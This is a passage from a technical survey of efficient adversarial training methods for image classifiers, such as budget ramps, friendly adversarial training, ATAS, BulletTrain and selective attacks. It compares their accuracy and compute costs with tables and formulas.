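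The same signal can be used to detect catastrophic overfitting. In a one-step run with a step size of 12/255, *l_X* rose sharply at epoch 23, just as robustness collapsed. Wang and colleagues used its rate of change to decide when to stop training, without an extra PGD test. Over five seeds, models stopped this way averaged 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 40.5% for those stopped using a PGD check, and varied less between seeds. Their clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower because training usually stopped sooner. A later paper, *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude*, reports that the size of the gradient correlates with the curvature of the loss surface and extends the experiments to ImageNet.

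### Raising the budget to train against larger attacks

When the perturbation budget is large, using full-strength attacks from the start can prevent a network from learning. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24/255, three times the usual one. Clean accuracy was 10.9% with a fixed budget, about the same as guessing among ten classes, and 58.4% when they raised the budget linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs.

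They explain this by the distance from each image to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. If the budget is smaller than this distance, lowering the worst-case loss tends to push the boundary away from the image. If the budget is larger, the worst perturbation lies beyond the boundary, and lowering the loss there may not push the boundary outwards. Distances are close to zero at the start of training, so a large budget exceeds nearly all of them, whereas a budget that starts at zero can grow with them.

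The ramp kept training from failing, but the network was still not robust at 24/255. Its robust accuracy at that budget was 9.66%, compared with 9.69% for the failed network. A classifier that gives every image the same answer gets 10% at any budget, so the failed network was close to this trivial solution. The ramp helped against smaller attacks, where the network kept 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 23.8% at 16/255. Training at 8/255 or 16/255 works without a ramp, and adding one changed robust accuracy at the training budget by at most one percentage point.

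Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, had less success with ramps on CIFAR-10. They tried linear and exponential schedules in several settings, and the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. On MNIST, raising the budget by 0.01 per epoch worked well, giving 91% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. It isn't clear why a ramp worked on CIFAR-10 for Ding and colleagues but not for Shaeiri and colleagues, though the networks and other training settings differed.

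Raising the attack strength in a single jump worked, although the gradual ramps failed. Shaeiri and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained at 8/255 and trained it for five more epochs at 16/255. Robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 18% to 32%, while clean accuracy fell from 87% to 75%. Jumping to 32/255 gave only 16% robust accuracy at 32/255 and reduced clean accuracy to 33%. Starting from an ordinarily trained network didn't work, which agrees with the finding that delaying adversarial training fails if the network has already converged on clean images.

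A larger budget does raise the cost when the number of steps grows in proportion to it. Their base recipe works this way, keeping the step size at 2/255 and taking 10 steps at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255. Under such a rule, a linear budget ramp halves the average number of steps. The five extra epochs at 16/255 would take about 105 passes per batch, adding only 6% to the 1,650 passes of the original 150-epoch run.

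Strengthening the attack gradually or in stages doesn't guarantee that the final robustness is real. On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues continued training at a budget of 0.5 and measured 80% robust accuracy with the attack used in training. That result is impossible against a perfect attacker, who could make all the digits identical by turning every pixel the same grey. A 1,000-step attack with smaller steps reduced accuracy to 30%, and another variant of the attack reduced it to between 14% and 20%.

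### Using a budget ramp to make two steps enough

At the usual budget of 8/255, the main use of a ramp is to support an attack that takes less compute. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) presents Ascending Constraint Adversarial Training (ACAT), which uses two attack steps instead of ten and raises the budget linearly throughout training. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve, so the weights move least when the attack is strongest.

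ACAT builds on TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, which briefly shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss before computing each update. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Addepalli and colleagues argue that if the loss changes smoothly with the weights, a good solution for one budget lies close to a good solution for a slightly larger one, so a small update can reach it.

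They compared ACAT with the ten-step version on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack.

| Network | Attack steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10, fixed budget | 80.47% | 49.87% |
| ResNet-18 | 2, rising budget | 82.41% | 49.80% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 10, fixed budget | 85.19% | 55.69% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 2, rising budget | 86.71% | 55.36% |

On the ResNet-18, the shorter attack cut the time per epoch from 228 seconds to 95. TRADES takes about K + 2 passes with a K-step attack, and the weight perturbation should add about two more, making about 14 passes for ten steps and 6 for two. The predicted time is therefore 43% of the ten-step version's, and the measured time was 42%.

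The ramp keeps the two-step attack reliable. With a fixed budget, two-step training lost both clean and robust accuracy, and its robustness fell towards the end of the run. With ACAT, the last epoch was within 0.1 points of the best one. Addepalli and colleagues also tested ACAT's other components in one-step training, starting from a network already trained up to a budget of 7.25/255. Stronger weight perturbation and a lower learning rate each delayed the collapse, so the ramp isn't the only source of ACAT's stability.

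Changing the training loss, rather than raising the budget, can also make two steps work. In the same comparison, NuAT, a two-step method that does this, reached 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on the ResNet-18, about a point higher than ACAT, and took 109 seconds per epoch. On the Wide ResNet, ACAT did slightly better, with 55.36% against NuAT's 54.76%.

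## How strong an attack does each example need?

An attack schedule treats every example in a batch alike, although some are much easier to perturb into an error than others. The network may misclassify one image after a single attack step and still classify another correctly after ten. Several methods attack every example but stop or scale each attack separately. They differ in which examples get the strongest attack. Friendly adversarial training and a one-step method called ATAS use weaker attacks on examples that are easily perturbed into an error, while convergence-based training tends to do the reverse.

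### Stopping once the network makes a mistake

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training. Its attack, PGD-K-τ, checks the network's prediction before every step. Once the network misclassifies the example, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. If the network never misclassifies it, the attack takes all K steps.

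In one of their CIFAR-10 set-ups, K is 10, each step moves a pixel by 0.007, and the budget is 0.031, or 8/255. With τ = 1, the attack on a hard example near the decision boundary might go like this:

1. The network classifies the clean image correctly, so the attack takes a step.
2. The prediction is still correct, so the attack takes another step.
3. The network now misclassifies the image. The attack takes one extra step and stops.

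Three steps can change a pixel by at most 0.021, about two-thirds of the budget. The network classifies an easy example correctly at every check, so the attack takes all ten steps and can reach the limit of the budget by the fifth. An image that the network misclassifies from the start gets one step, or none if τ = 0.

Zhang and colleagues stopped the attack as soon as the network misclassified the image, to avoid what they call cross-over mixture. A full attack can push an image well past the decision boundary, into a region where the network also has to fit clean images of another class. They trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of its seventh layer. The two classes were separate for clean images, heavily mixed after a 20-step PGD attack, and much less mixed when the attack stopped at the first error.

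On a ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell as τ increased, while robust accuracy levelled off at around τ = 2. Larger values therefore use more compute without a clear benefit.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the attack passes per example over 100 epochs, with τ from 0 to 3. The average was well below K but rose during training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate dropped. The attack gets longer because the network becomes harder to fool, so no schedule is needed to lengthen it.

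The saving therefore shrinks as the network learns to resist the attack. Suppose successful attacks take 3 steps on average and the rest take 10. The average is 3.7 steps if the network resists the attack on 10% of the training examples, and 6.5 if it resists on 50%. At 50%, an update takes 7.5 passes instead of 11, plus up to a third of a pass for the final check on each example that stops early.

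Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) independently proposed a similar method, adversarial training with early stopping (ATES), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*. It also starts with easier attacks. They wanted to limit the loss of clean accuracy and to keep networks from predicting the same class for every image when the budget is large. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that early stopping helps with large budgets. On a ResNet-18, full PGD training largely failed at budgets above about 15/255, while friendly training still worked, although with τ = 3 its performance dropped above about 23/255.

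### Stopping when the attack has converged

A misclassified image may still be far from the worst perturbation the budget allows. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure how much the attack still has to gain. Their first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, g\rangle = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)$$

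Here *x⁰* is the original image and *xᵏ* is the image after *k* steps. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching pixel values and adding the results. FOSC is the most the loss could still rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. It is zero when the gradient is zero or when every pixel has moved as far as the budget allows in the direction of its gradient. It therefore avoids the ambiguity of DEAT's signal at the edge of the budget.

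For example, if an image has two pixels, the budget is 1 and the gradient stays at (3, −1), FOSC is 4 before the attack. Once the first pixel has moved by +1, FOSC is 1, because only the second pixel can still raise the loss. Once the second pixel has moved by −1, FOSC is 0.

Wang and colleagues checked the measure by sorting perturbed CIFAR-10 test images into 20 groups by FOSC. Accuracy decreased roughly linearly from the groups with higher FOSC to those with lower FOSC.

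In training, the attack on each example stops once its FOSC falls below a threshold for epoch *t*:

$$c_t = \max\!\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\right)$$

The CIFAR-10 run lasts 120 epochs, with *c*_max set to 0.5 and *T′* to 100. The threshold starts at 0.5, reaches 0.25 at epoch 50 and 0.05 at epoch 90, and stays at zero from epoch 100. FOSC is never negative, so a threshold of zero never stops an attack early, and the last 20 epochs are full PGD training.

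This rule can give easy examples fewer steps than hard ones. When the network is confident and correct, the gradient is usually small, so FOSC may be below the threshold almost immediately. An image near the decision boundary usually has a larger gradient, so its attack continues longer. But Croce and Hein found that gradients can round to zero in very confident networks, and FOSC would then be zero even though the attack had achieved nothing.

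Wang and colleagues also prove a result about how much an unfinished attack matters. If every attack ends with FOSC at or below δ, the squared gradient of the worst-case training loss, averaged over *T* updates, is at most

$$4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, Δ is how far the initial loss is above its minimum, and *L* and *L_θx* bound how fast gradients can change. Training for longer shrinks the term with *T* but not the term with δ, so more updates can't make up for unfinished attacks. This supports tightening the threshold late in training. However, the proof assumes that the loss curves downwards with a curvature of at least μ throughout the budget, which may not be true for a ReLU network.

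### What early stopping did to accuracy

The results below are for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, tested at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The C&W test also takes PGD steps but maximises a loss based on the margin between classes.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 test | C&W test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum (more steps over time) | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
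| Convergence-based | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

At the usual training budget, friendly training raised clean accuracy by 2 points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. Doubling that budget raised robust accuracy to 4.1 points above PGD-7's under the PGD-20 attack, but only 1.9 points above under C&W. The PGD-7 figures come from the original experiments by Mądry et al. and are a weak baseline by later standards.

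TRADES is a stronger baseline, and compared with it, friendly training mostly gained clean accuracy by losing robust accuracy, or the reverse. With β = 6 and ten attack steps, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20. The friendly version reached 86.60% and 55.98% when trained at 8/255, and 84.39% and 57.12% when trained at 16/255.

Wang and colleagues also compared convergence-based training with PGD-10 on an eight-layer network under the same training settings. Convergence-based training raised clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17% and PGD-20 accuracy from 40.02% to 42.40%, but it raised accuracy under C&W by less than one percentage point.

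### A batch runs until its slowest attack ends

Stopping individual attacks early may not shorten the run, because a GPU processes the whole batch at once. Wang and colleagues' algorithm marks each finished example with a zero, which cancels further changes to its pixels. The network still runs on the whole batch until every example has finished or the attack reaches its limit of K steps.

If 5% of examples need all ten steps, a random batch of 128 has about a 0.14% chance of containing none of them, so nearly every batch takes ten attack passes, as in full PGD training.

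To save computation, the code has to remove finished examples from the batch after each step. Suppose 68 of the 128 attacks stop after three steps and the other 60 take ten. Without removal, the network processes 1,280 images in total. With removal, it processes 128 images in each of the first three steps and 60 in each of the other seven, or 804 altogether, which is 37% fewer. The time saved may be smaller on a GPU with spare capacity. If batch normalisation uses statistics from the current batch, removing examples also changes the gradients of those that remain.

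### Changing the step size instead

ATAS avoids this problem by giving every example one attack step and varying only its size. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, set the step from a running average *v* of each example's squared gradient norm:

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)\|g\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v}}$$

On CIFAR-10, β is 0.5, *c* is 0.01 and γ/*c* is 16/255. An example whose gradient norm is close to zero gets a step of nearly 16/255. At a norm of 0.01 the step is 8/255, and at 0.03 it is 4/255. The attack already computes this gradient, so the rule adds no forward or backward passes.

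The idea came from a study of catastrophic overfitting, in which Huang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by their average gradient norm in a successful one-step run. They then trained a new network with a step of 14/255, large enough to cause a collapse. The loss surface became distorted first around the tenth of images with the largest gradients. They also trained networks on subsets of the images, and those trained on large-gradient subsets collapsed first as the step size increased.

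A small step from a random start can't reach the whole budget, so ATAS starts from stored perturbations, a technique Zheng and colleagues introduced in ATTA. For ImageNet, it shrinks each stored perturbation from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 and enlarges it before use. This reduces storage by a factor of 49, from about 770 gigabytes to 16.

The table below compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

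| Network | Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 80.13% | 45.97% | 1.23 |
| ResNet-18 | FGSM with random start | 83.99% | 42.95% | 0.22 |
| ResNet-18 | ATTA | 82.16% | 42.51% | 0.30 |
| ResNet-18 | ATAS | 81.22% | 45.38% | 0.30 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | PGD-10 | 85.00% | 51.27% | 8.49 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | FGSM with random start | 80.21% | 0.00% | 1.67 |
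| Wide ResNet-28-10 | ATTA | 85.90% | 46.84% | 1.70 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | ATAS | 85.96% | 48.72% | 1.63 |

ATAS took 24% of PGD-10's time on the ResNet-18 and 19% on the Wide ResNet, close to the 18% expected from two passes instead of eleven. Huang and colleagues treat the comparison with ATTA as a test of the adaptive rule, since the two methods differ only in step size. But ATTA used its default step of about half the budget, so the two methods probably also differed in average step size. A larger fixed step might have produced some of the gain.

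On ImageNet at 2/255, ATAS reached 46.01% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-50, compared with 45.00% for ATTA. ATAS also had 2.5 points higher clean accuracy, but took 120 hours to train instead of 112.

Huang and colleagues also argue that a simplified version of ATAS always has a better convergence bound than one with fixed steps. Their stated bounds don't quite support this. For long runs, the part that differs between them has the ratio

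$$(1-\beta)^{1/4}\;\frac{\text{root-mean-square gradient norm}}{\text{mean gradient norm}}$$

where a value above 1 favours the adaptive rule. They invert the factor containing β, which makes the ratio look greater than 1 in every case. At β = 0.5 the factor is 0.84, so the root-mean-square norm has to exceed the mean by at least 19%. A few very large gradients could easily produce such a gap. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the pixels, which isn't true of deep networks.

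*SORA* argues that catastrophic overfitting affects all examples at once, so it adapts a single step size for the whole network. It measures how much the gradient changed between the start and end of the previous attack step, and shortens the next step if the change was large. Each pixel then moves by a random amount up to the step size. The weight update already computes the gradient at the end of the attack step, so training still takes two passes.

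On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *SORA* used the longest permitted step after the first few batches, so adapting the step made little difference. But on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, removing the adaptive rule cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. The complete method reached 35.54% under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM.

### A separate budget for each example

MMA training, from Ding and colleagues, gives each example its own budget, equal to its estimated distance from the decision boundary. It runs PGD at an initial budget, then uses binary search along the resulting direction to find the point where the prediction changes. The network trains on the image at that point, unless the distance exceeds a chosen maximum. MMA training does not perturb images that the network already misclassifies.

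Ding and his co-authors prove that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point moves the boundary further from the image. The theorem assumes the exact nearest point, but PGD and the search only approximate it.

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) groups MMA with friendly training and ATES because all three use misclassification to decide how far an attack should go. But MMA doesn't save computation. Ten halvings, for example, add ten forward runs to the PGD attack, or about 3.3 passes. MMA's advantage is that it doesn't have to use the same fixed budget for every image.

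### Do weaker attacks on hard examples limit robustness?

One objection to friendly training and ATAS is that weaker attacks on hard examples may raise clean accuracy but lower the highest robust accuracy the network can reach. A network that never trains on the strongest perturbations of those images may not learn to resist them.

Friendly training partly avoids this because its attacks get longer as the network becomes more robust. Once the network can resist a three-step attack on an image, the next attack on that image goes further, up to the full K steps. The only images that never get a full attack are those the network keeps misclassifying, and full PGD training may not make the network robust on those either. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) separates the examples that mainly improve accuracy from those that mainly improve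 robustness. If that distinction holds, the effect of a weaker attack depends on which kind of example receives it.

With both networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ATAS had higher clean accuracy than PGD-10, by 1.0 to 2.3 points, and lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. These results are consistent with the objection, but they don't isolate the effect of treating hard examples differently, because ATAS also takes one attack step instead of ten.

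ATTA is a better comparison because it also takes one step but uses the same step size for every example. ATAS was more robust than ATTA in all four cases, by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and had lower clean accuracy in three of them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right, and it suggests that the gap between ATAS and PGD-10 comes mainly from using a single step.

That conclusion may not extend to friendly training, which shortens a multi-step attack and has less to gain from avoiding catastrophic overfitting. Zhang and colleagues found that stopping at the first error gave lower robust accuracy than taking one more step. With a well-chosen τ, the drop in robust accuracy was small under PGD and C&W, but AutoAttack is a stricter test and could reveal a larger one.

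## Which examples in a batch need to be attacked?

Friendly training, convergence-based training and ATAS weaken some attacks but still treat every example as a candidate for attack. Selective adversarial training attacks only some of the examples in each batch and trains on the rest unperturbed. Attacking half of the training images gives nearly the same robustness as attacking all of them, and a random half does about as well as a half chosen for difficulty. Researchers have proposed many selection rules, and two recent studies reach different conclusions about whether selecting by margin beats selecting at random.

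### Robustness spreads beyond the attacked images

Most selective methods choose again for every batch, so over a whole run the network may train on an attacked version of nearly every image. Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*, ran a harder test. Before training, they split the training set into a part A, which they attacked throughout, and a part B, which they never attacked:

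$$\min_\theta \; w_A \sum_{(x,y)\in A} \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;+\; w_B \sum_{(x,y)\in B} L(\theta, x, y)$$

The weights *w_A* and *w_B* were 1 unless stated otherwise. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-18, with PGD-7 for training and AutoAttack for testing. The perturbation budget was 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length).

In one set of runs, Losch and colleagues used a single class as part A. Attacking only the cats during training gave 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, while attacking only the cars gave 17.1%, the lowest of the ten results. Training without any attacks gave robust accuracy close to zero.

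Attacking the animal classes, which are harder to classify, generally made the other classes more robust than attacking the vehicle classes did. Similarity between classes doesn't explain which ones give the most robustness to others. Attacking cars gave 35% robust accuracy on trucks, whereas attacking cats gave 53% and birds 56%. The attacked class can also come from outside the original dataset. Losch and colleagues added 2,500 images of rodents from CIFAR-100 as an eleventh class and attacked only those, which gave 33.3% robust accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

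This transfer depends heavily on the budget. Attacking only cats gave 58.0% on the other classes with half the budget and 12.0% with double the budget. Attacking only cars gave 27.6% and 3.1%.

Attacking a single class may also teach the network a shortcut. In all ten runs, the attacked class was more robust than after full adversarial training. Birds, for example, reached 80% robust accuracy when they were the only attacked class and 53% when every class was attacked. If only birds are perturbed in training, the network can learn to treat the perturbation as a sign of a bird. That would raise robust accuracy on birds and lower it on everything else, so the single-class results may understate how well robustness transfers. Attacking images from all classes removes this cue.

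### Half of the training set is nearly enough

Losch and colleagues then chose individual images instead of whole classes. They ranked the images by the entropy of an ordinary classifier's predictions, averaged over its training epochs:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

Here *p_k* is the probability the classifier gives to class *k*. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. The table below shows the CIFAR-10 results from attacking only the images with the highest entropy. The second column is 1 + ρK with K = 7, which excludes the compute for ranking the images.

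| Share of images attacked | Passes per update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, ℓ2, ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 30% | 3.1 | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 5.9 | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 8.0 | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking the first tenth of the images provides most of the robustness, and attacking the last half adds only 2.7 points. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100, on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and under the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255. For the ℓ∞ runs, Losch and colleagues used smaller attack steps because training could otherwise fail when the attacked part was small.

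Attacking a random subset of images worked about as well as attacking those with the highest entropy, on all three datasets and at every subset size. Attacking the lowest-entropy images was clearly worse. A selection rule can therefore do worse than random selection if it favors easy images, but deliberately avoiding them gains little because a random subset already contains enough difficult ones. Losch and colleagues concluded that closeness to the decision boundary plays a minor role and suggested that the diversity of the attacked images matters more. They had expected images near the boundary to contribute most.

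On CIFAR-100, two other measures of difficulty gave similar results to entropy. One is based on how confident the prediction is, and the other on how much an image's gradients vary during training. Across all three measures, robust accuracy was between 21.0% and 22.3% when a tenth of the images were attacked, and between 38.0% and 38.8% when half were.

Unlike choosing a random subset, ranking also requires an ordinary training run beforehand. If that run is as long as the adversarial one, it adds the equivalent of one pass per update, which raises the total from 4.5 passes to 5.5 when 50% of the examples are attacked.

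When only a small part of the training data is attacked, raising its weight in the loss can improve robustness. Losch and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, attacking images from only 10 of the 100 classes, then retrained its final layers on CIFAR-10 and measured robustness there. When all images had equal weight, robust accuracy was 8%. Multiplying the loss on attacked images by nine, so that attacked and unattacked images had the same total weight, raised it to 30%. With still larger weights, attacking 30% of the original training images gave nearly as much robustness on the new task as full adversarial training. The weight on attacked images can therefore matter as much as their number, which complicates comparisons between methods with different losses.

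### A random share that grows

If a random subset does about as well as a carefully chosen one, the simplest selection rule is to draw one from each batch. Jung, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Dynamic Batch-level Attack Control*, combine this with a schedule. As Zhan and colleagues describe the method, known as DBAC, it works as follows:

1. Look up the share of the batch to attack at this point in training.
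2. Draw that share of the images at random and attack them.
3. Put the attacked images back with the unperturbed ones, and update the weights on the mixed batch.

The attacked share, ρ, rises during training, from 50% to 100% in the range that Zhan and colleagues give. This is an attack schedule that changes ρ instead of K. If the share rises linearly and each attack has ten steps, ρ averages 0.75 and an update takes 8.5 passes on average, 23% fewer than full PGD training. Choosing the images takes no extra passes.

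Unlike the fixed split in Losch and colleagues' experiments, a random draw leaves almost no image unattacked for the whole run. Even with a constant share of 25%, each image would be attacked in about 25 of 100 epochs, and the chance of a given image never being attacked would be less than one in a trillion. If half of the images can go without attacks for the whole run, occasional gaps should do less damage. DBAC always attacks at least half of the batch, which is a cautious choice in this respect.

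### Predicting which attacks will succeed

In *BulletTrain*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021) divide the images in a batch into three groups. The network misclassifies outliers even without an attack. It classifies boundary examples correctly only before the attack, and robust examples correctly both before and after it. Hua and colleagues hypothesized that boundary examples contribute most to robustness, because the network can still learn to resist the attack on them.

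They tested this on MNIST by removing the attack from one group at a time. To sort the images accurately, they ran a ten-step attack on all of them, which would take too much compute in a practical method. Training with seven steps on every image gave 90.6% robust accuracy. Without attacks on boundary examples, robust accuracy never exceeded 40%. Without attacks on robust examples, the best result was 89.2%, and without attacks on outliers it was about a point above the 90.6% baseline. Attacks on outliers therefore seem wasted. This is consistent with friendly training, which stops the attack almost at once on images the network already gets wrong.

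BulletTrain has to predict the groups before it runs the attack. It uses the variance of the network's predicted class probabilities, with a minus sign if the prediction is wrong. With ten classes, a prediction that gives 100% to one class has a variance of 0.09. A prediction split evenly between two classes has a variance of 0.04, and one that gives every class 10% has a variance of zero. A high positive value therefore suggests that the image is far from the decision boundary. The algorithm then works like this:

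1. Run the clean images forwards and compute the signed variance for each.
2. Label every image with a negative value as an outlier.
3. Estimate the share of robust examples from a running average of how many images in recent batches the network still classified correctly after the attack. Multiply this by 0.8 to be cautious.
4. Label that share of the batch, starting from the highest signed variance, as robust, and label the remaining images as boundary examples.
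5. Give boundary examples the full ten attack steps, robust examples two or fewer, and outliers none.

TRADES already requires the forward run in stage one, so choosing the images adds almost no compute. Plain PGD training doesn't require that run, so choosing them would add about a third of a pass.

In a typical run with TRADES on CIFAR-10, 28% of the images were boundary examples, 54% robust and 18% outliers. In a batch of 128, about 36 images get a ten-step attack, 69 get a two-step attack and 23 get none. The average is 3.9 steps per image instead of ten.

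The prediction is far from exact. If the robust share of 54% is 0.8 times the share that withstood the attack, about 68% of images withstood it. At most 54 percentage points of that can come from the robust group, so about half of the supposed boundary examples must also have withstood the full attack. A more accurate prediction could save many of the attack steps.

The table below shows Hua and colleagues' results with a Wide ResNet-34-10. The last column is their estimate of the factor by which each version reduces compute compared with ordinary TRADES.

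| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20 test) | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 10 steps for every image | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1.0 |
| TRADES, 3 steps for every image | 84.47% | 53.52% | 2.8 |
| TRADES, 2 steps for every image | 85.43% | 50.56% | 3.7 |
| BulletTrain, 10 boundary and 2 robust steps | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.3 |
| BulletTrain, 10 boundary and 0 robust steps | 87.50% | 52.10% | 3.0 |
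| BulletTrain, 3 boundary and 2 robust steps | 86.66% | 55.93% | 3.7 |

With ten attack steps for boundary examples and two for robust ones, BulletTrain came within 0.1 points of TRADES under a 1,000-step PGD attack with five restarts. It also raised MART's clean accuracy from 84.17% to 86.60% and its robust accuracy from 57.39% to 58.74%, with less than half the compute.

The last two rows suggest that attacking many images lightly is better than attacking a few thoroughly. Removing the two attack steps from robust examples lowered robust accuracy by more than 4 points. Cutting the attack on boundary examples from ten steps to three lowered it by only 0.4 points and saved more compute.

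The comparison with two-step TRADES is harder to interpret. Both take about two steps per image on average, yet BulletTrain was 5.4 points more robust. Some of the gain could come from not attacking outliers, and some from the larger steps BulletTrain uses when it takes only two. Hua and colleagues didn't compare BulletTrain with a version that assigns the same step counts to images at random, so their results don't show how much the prediction contributes.

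### Choosing after the attack

*Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, 2023) attacks the whole batch before choosing images by their loss. The algorithm pools the clean and attacked versions of every image, runs a forward pass on all of them, and uses only the half with the highest cross-entropy loss in the backward pass that updates the weights.

Dropping half of the update's backward run saves very little, because the attack accounts for most of the compute and the algorithm still runs it on every image. The attack takes 20 passes, one per step, and the update on both versions of the batch takes two more. Halving the backward run saves about two-thirds of a pass out of these 22, or 3%. The measured saving in training time was 2%.

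The method may still be useful for its effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, keeping half of the pool gave slightly higher clean accuracy than keeping all of it, with similar robust accuracy under a PGD test. Keeping less than half brought no further benefit. The selection contained mostly attacked images at first, and clean ones became more common after a few epochs.

Mendonça and colleagues also proposed adjusting the selected share *P* after each epoch, according to the latest accuracy *a*:

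$$P_t = (1 - a_{t-1})\,P_{t-1}$$

If applied as written, this rule would soon select almost no examples. At a constant accuracy of 50%, the share of examples attacked would halve every epoch and fall below 0.1% after ten epochs. The adaptive run took longer than the run with a fixed share of 50%, so the code probably used a different rule from the published one.

### Choosing by margin or gradient direction

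To save attack steps, a rule has to choose before the attack. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, proposed two ways to do this. (They are a different team from the one behind Amata.) One of their rules uses the margin. An image with a margin near zero lies close to the decision boundary, at least as measured by the network's scores, so it is more likely to be chosen. Each image *x* gets a weight and a probability of selection:

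$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|\text{margin}(x)| + c}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

The small constant *c* prevents division by zero. Suppose a batch contains four images, and *c* is small enough to ignore.

| Image | Score of correct class | Highest other score | Margin | Weight | Probability of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 7% |
| Ship | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 27% |
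| Frog | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 53% |
| Truck | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.50 | 13% |

With a share of 25%, the algorithm picks one image, and just over half the time it picks the frog. With a share of 50%, it picks two. If it picks the frog first and can't pick it again, it has a 57% chance of picking the ship second.

The other rules would treat these images differently. The network misclassifies the truck, so BulletTrain would leave it unperturbed, while a rule that picks the images with the highest loss would probably choose it first. Margin selection ignores the sign of the margin, so the truck has the same chance of being selected as a correctly classified image with a margin of 2. A random draw would give each image a 25% chance.

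Ye and colleagues' other rule, gradient matching, compares the direction in which each image would change the weights with the average direction for the batch:

$$\text{sim}(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\, \bar g\big), \qquad w(x) = \max(\text{sim}(x), 0)$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the clean loss on one image with respect to the weights, and *ḡ* is its average over the batch. The rule is meant to attack the images that most influence the update, but cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradient, so an image that barely affects the weights can still score highly. The rule also needs a separate weight gradient for every image, which takes more computation and memory than an ordinary backward pass, which computes only the average. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, storing 128 of these gradients as 32-bit numbers would take about 5.6 gigabytes.

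With either rule, the algorithm draws images at random for the first two epochs, because an untrained network's scores mean little. The training loss then combines the average loss on the selected set *S* with the average clean loss on the whole batch *B*:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

When margin selection attacks 25% of the images with ten steps each, the attack takes 2.5 passes. Scoring the clean images, which also gives the margins, takes one pass, and the update on the attacked images takes 0.25, for a total of 3.75. The measured running time fell by much less than this count suggests.

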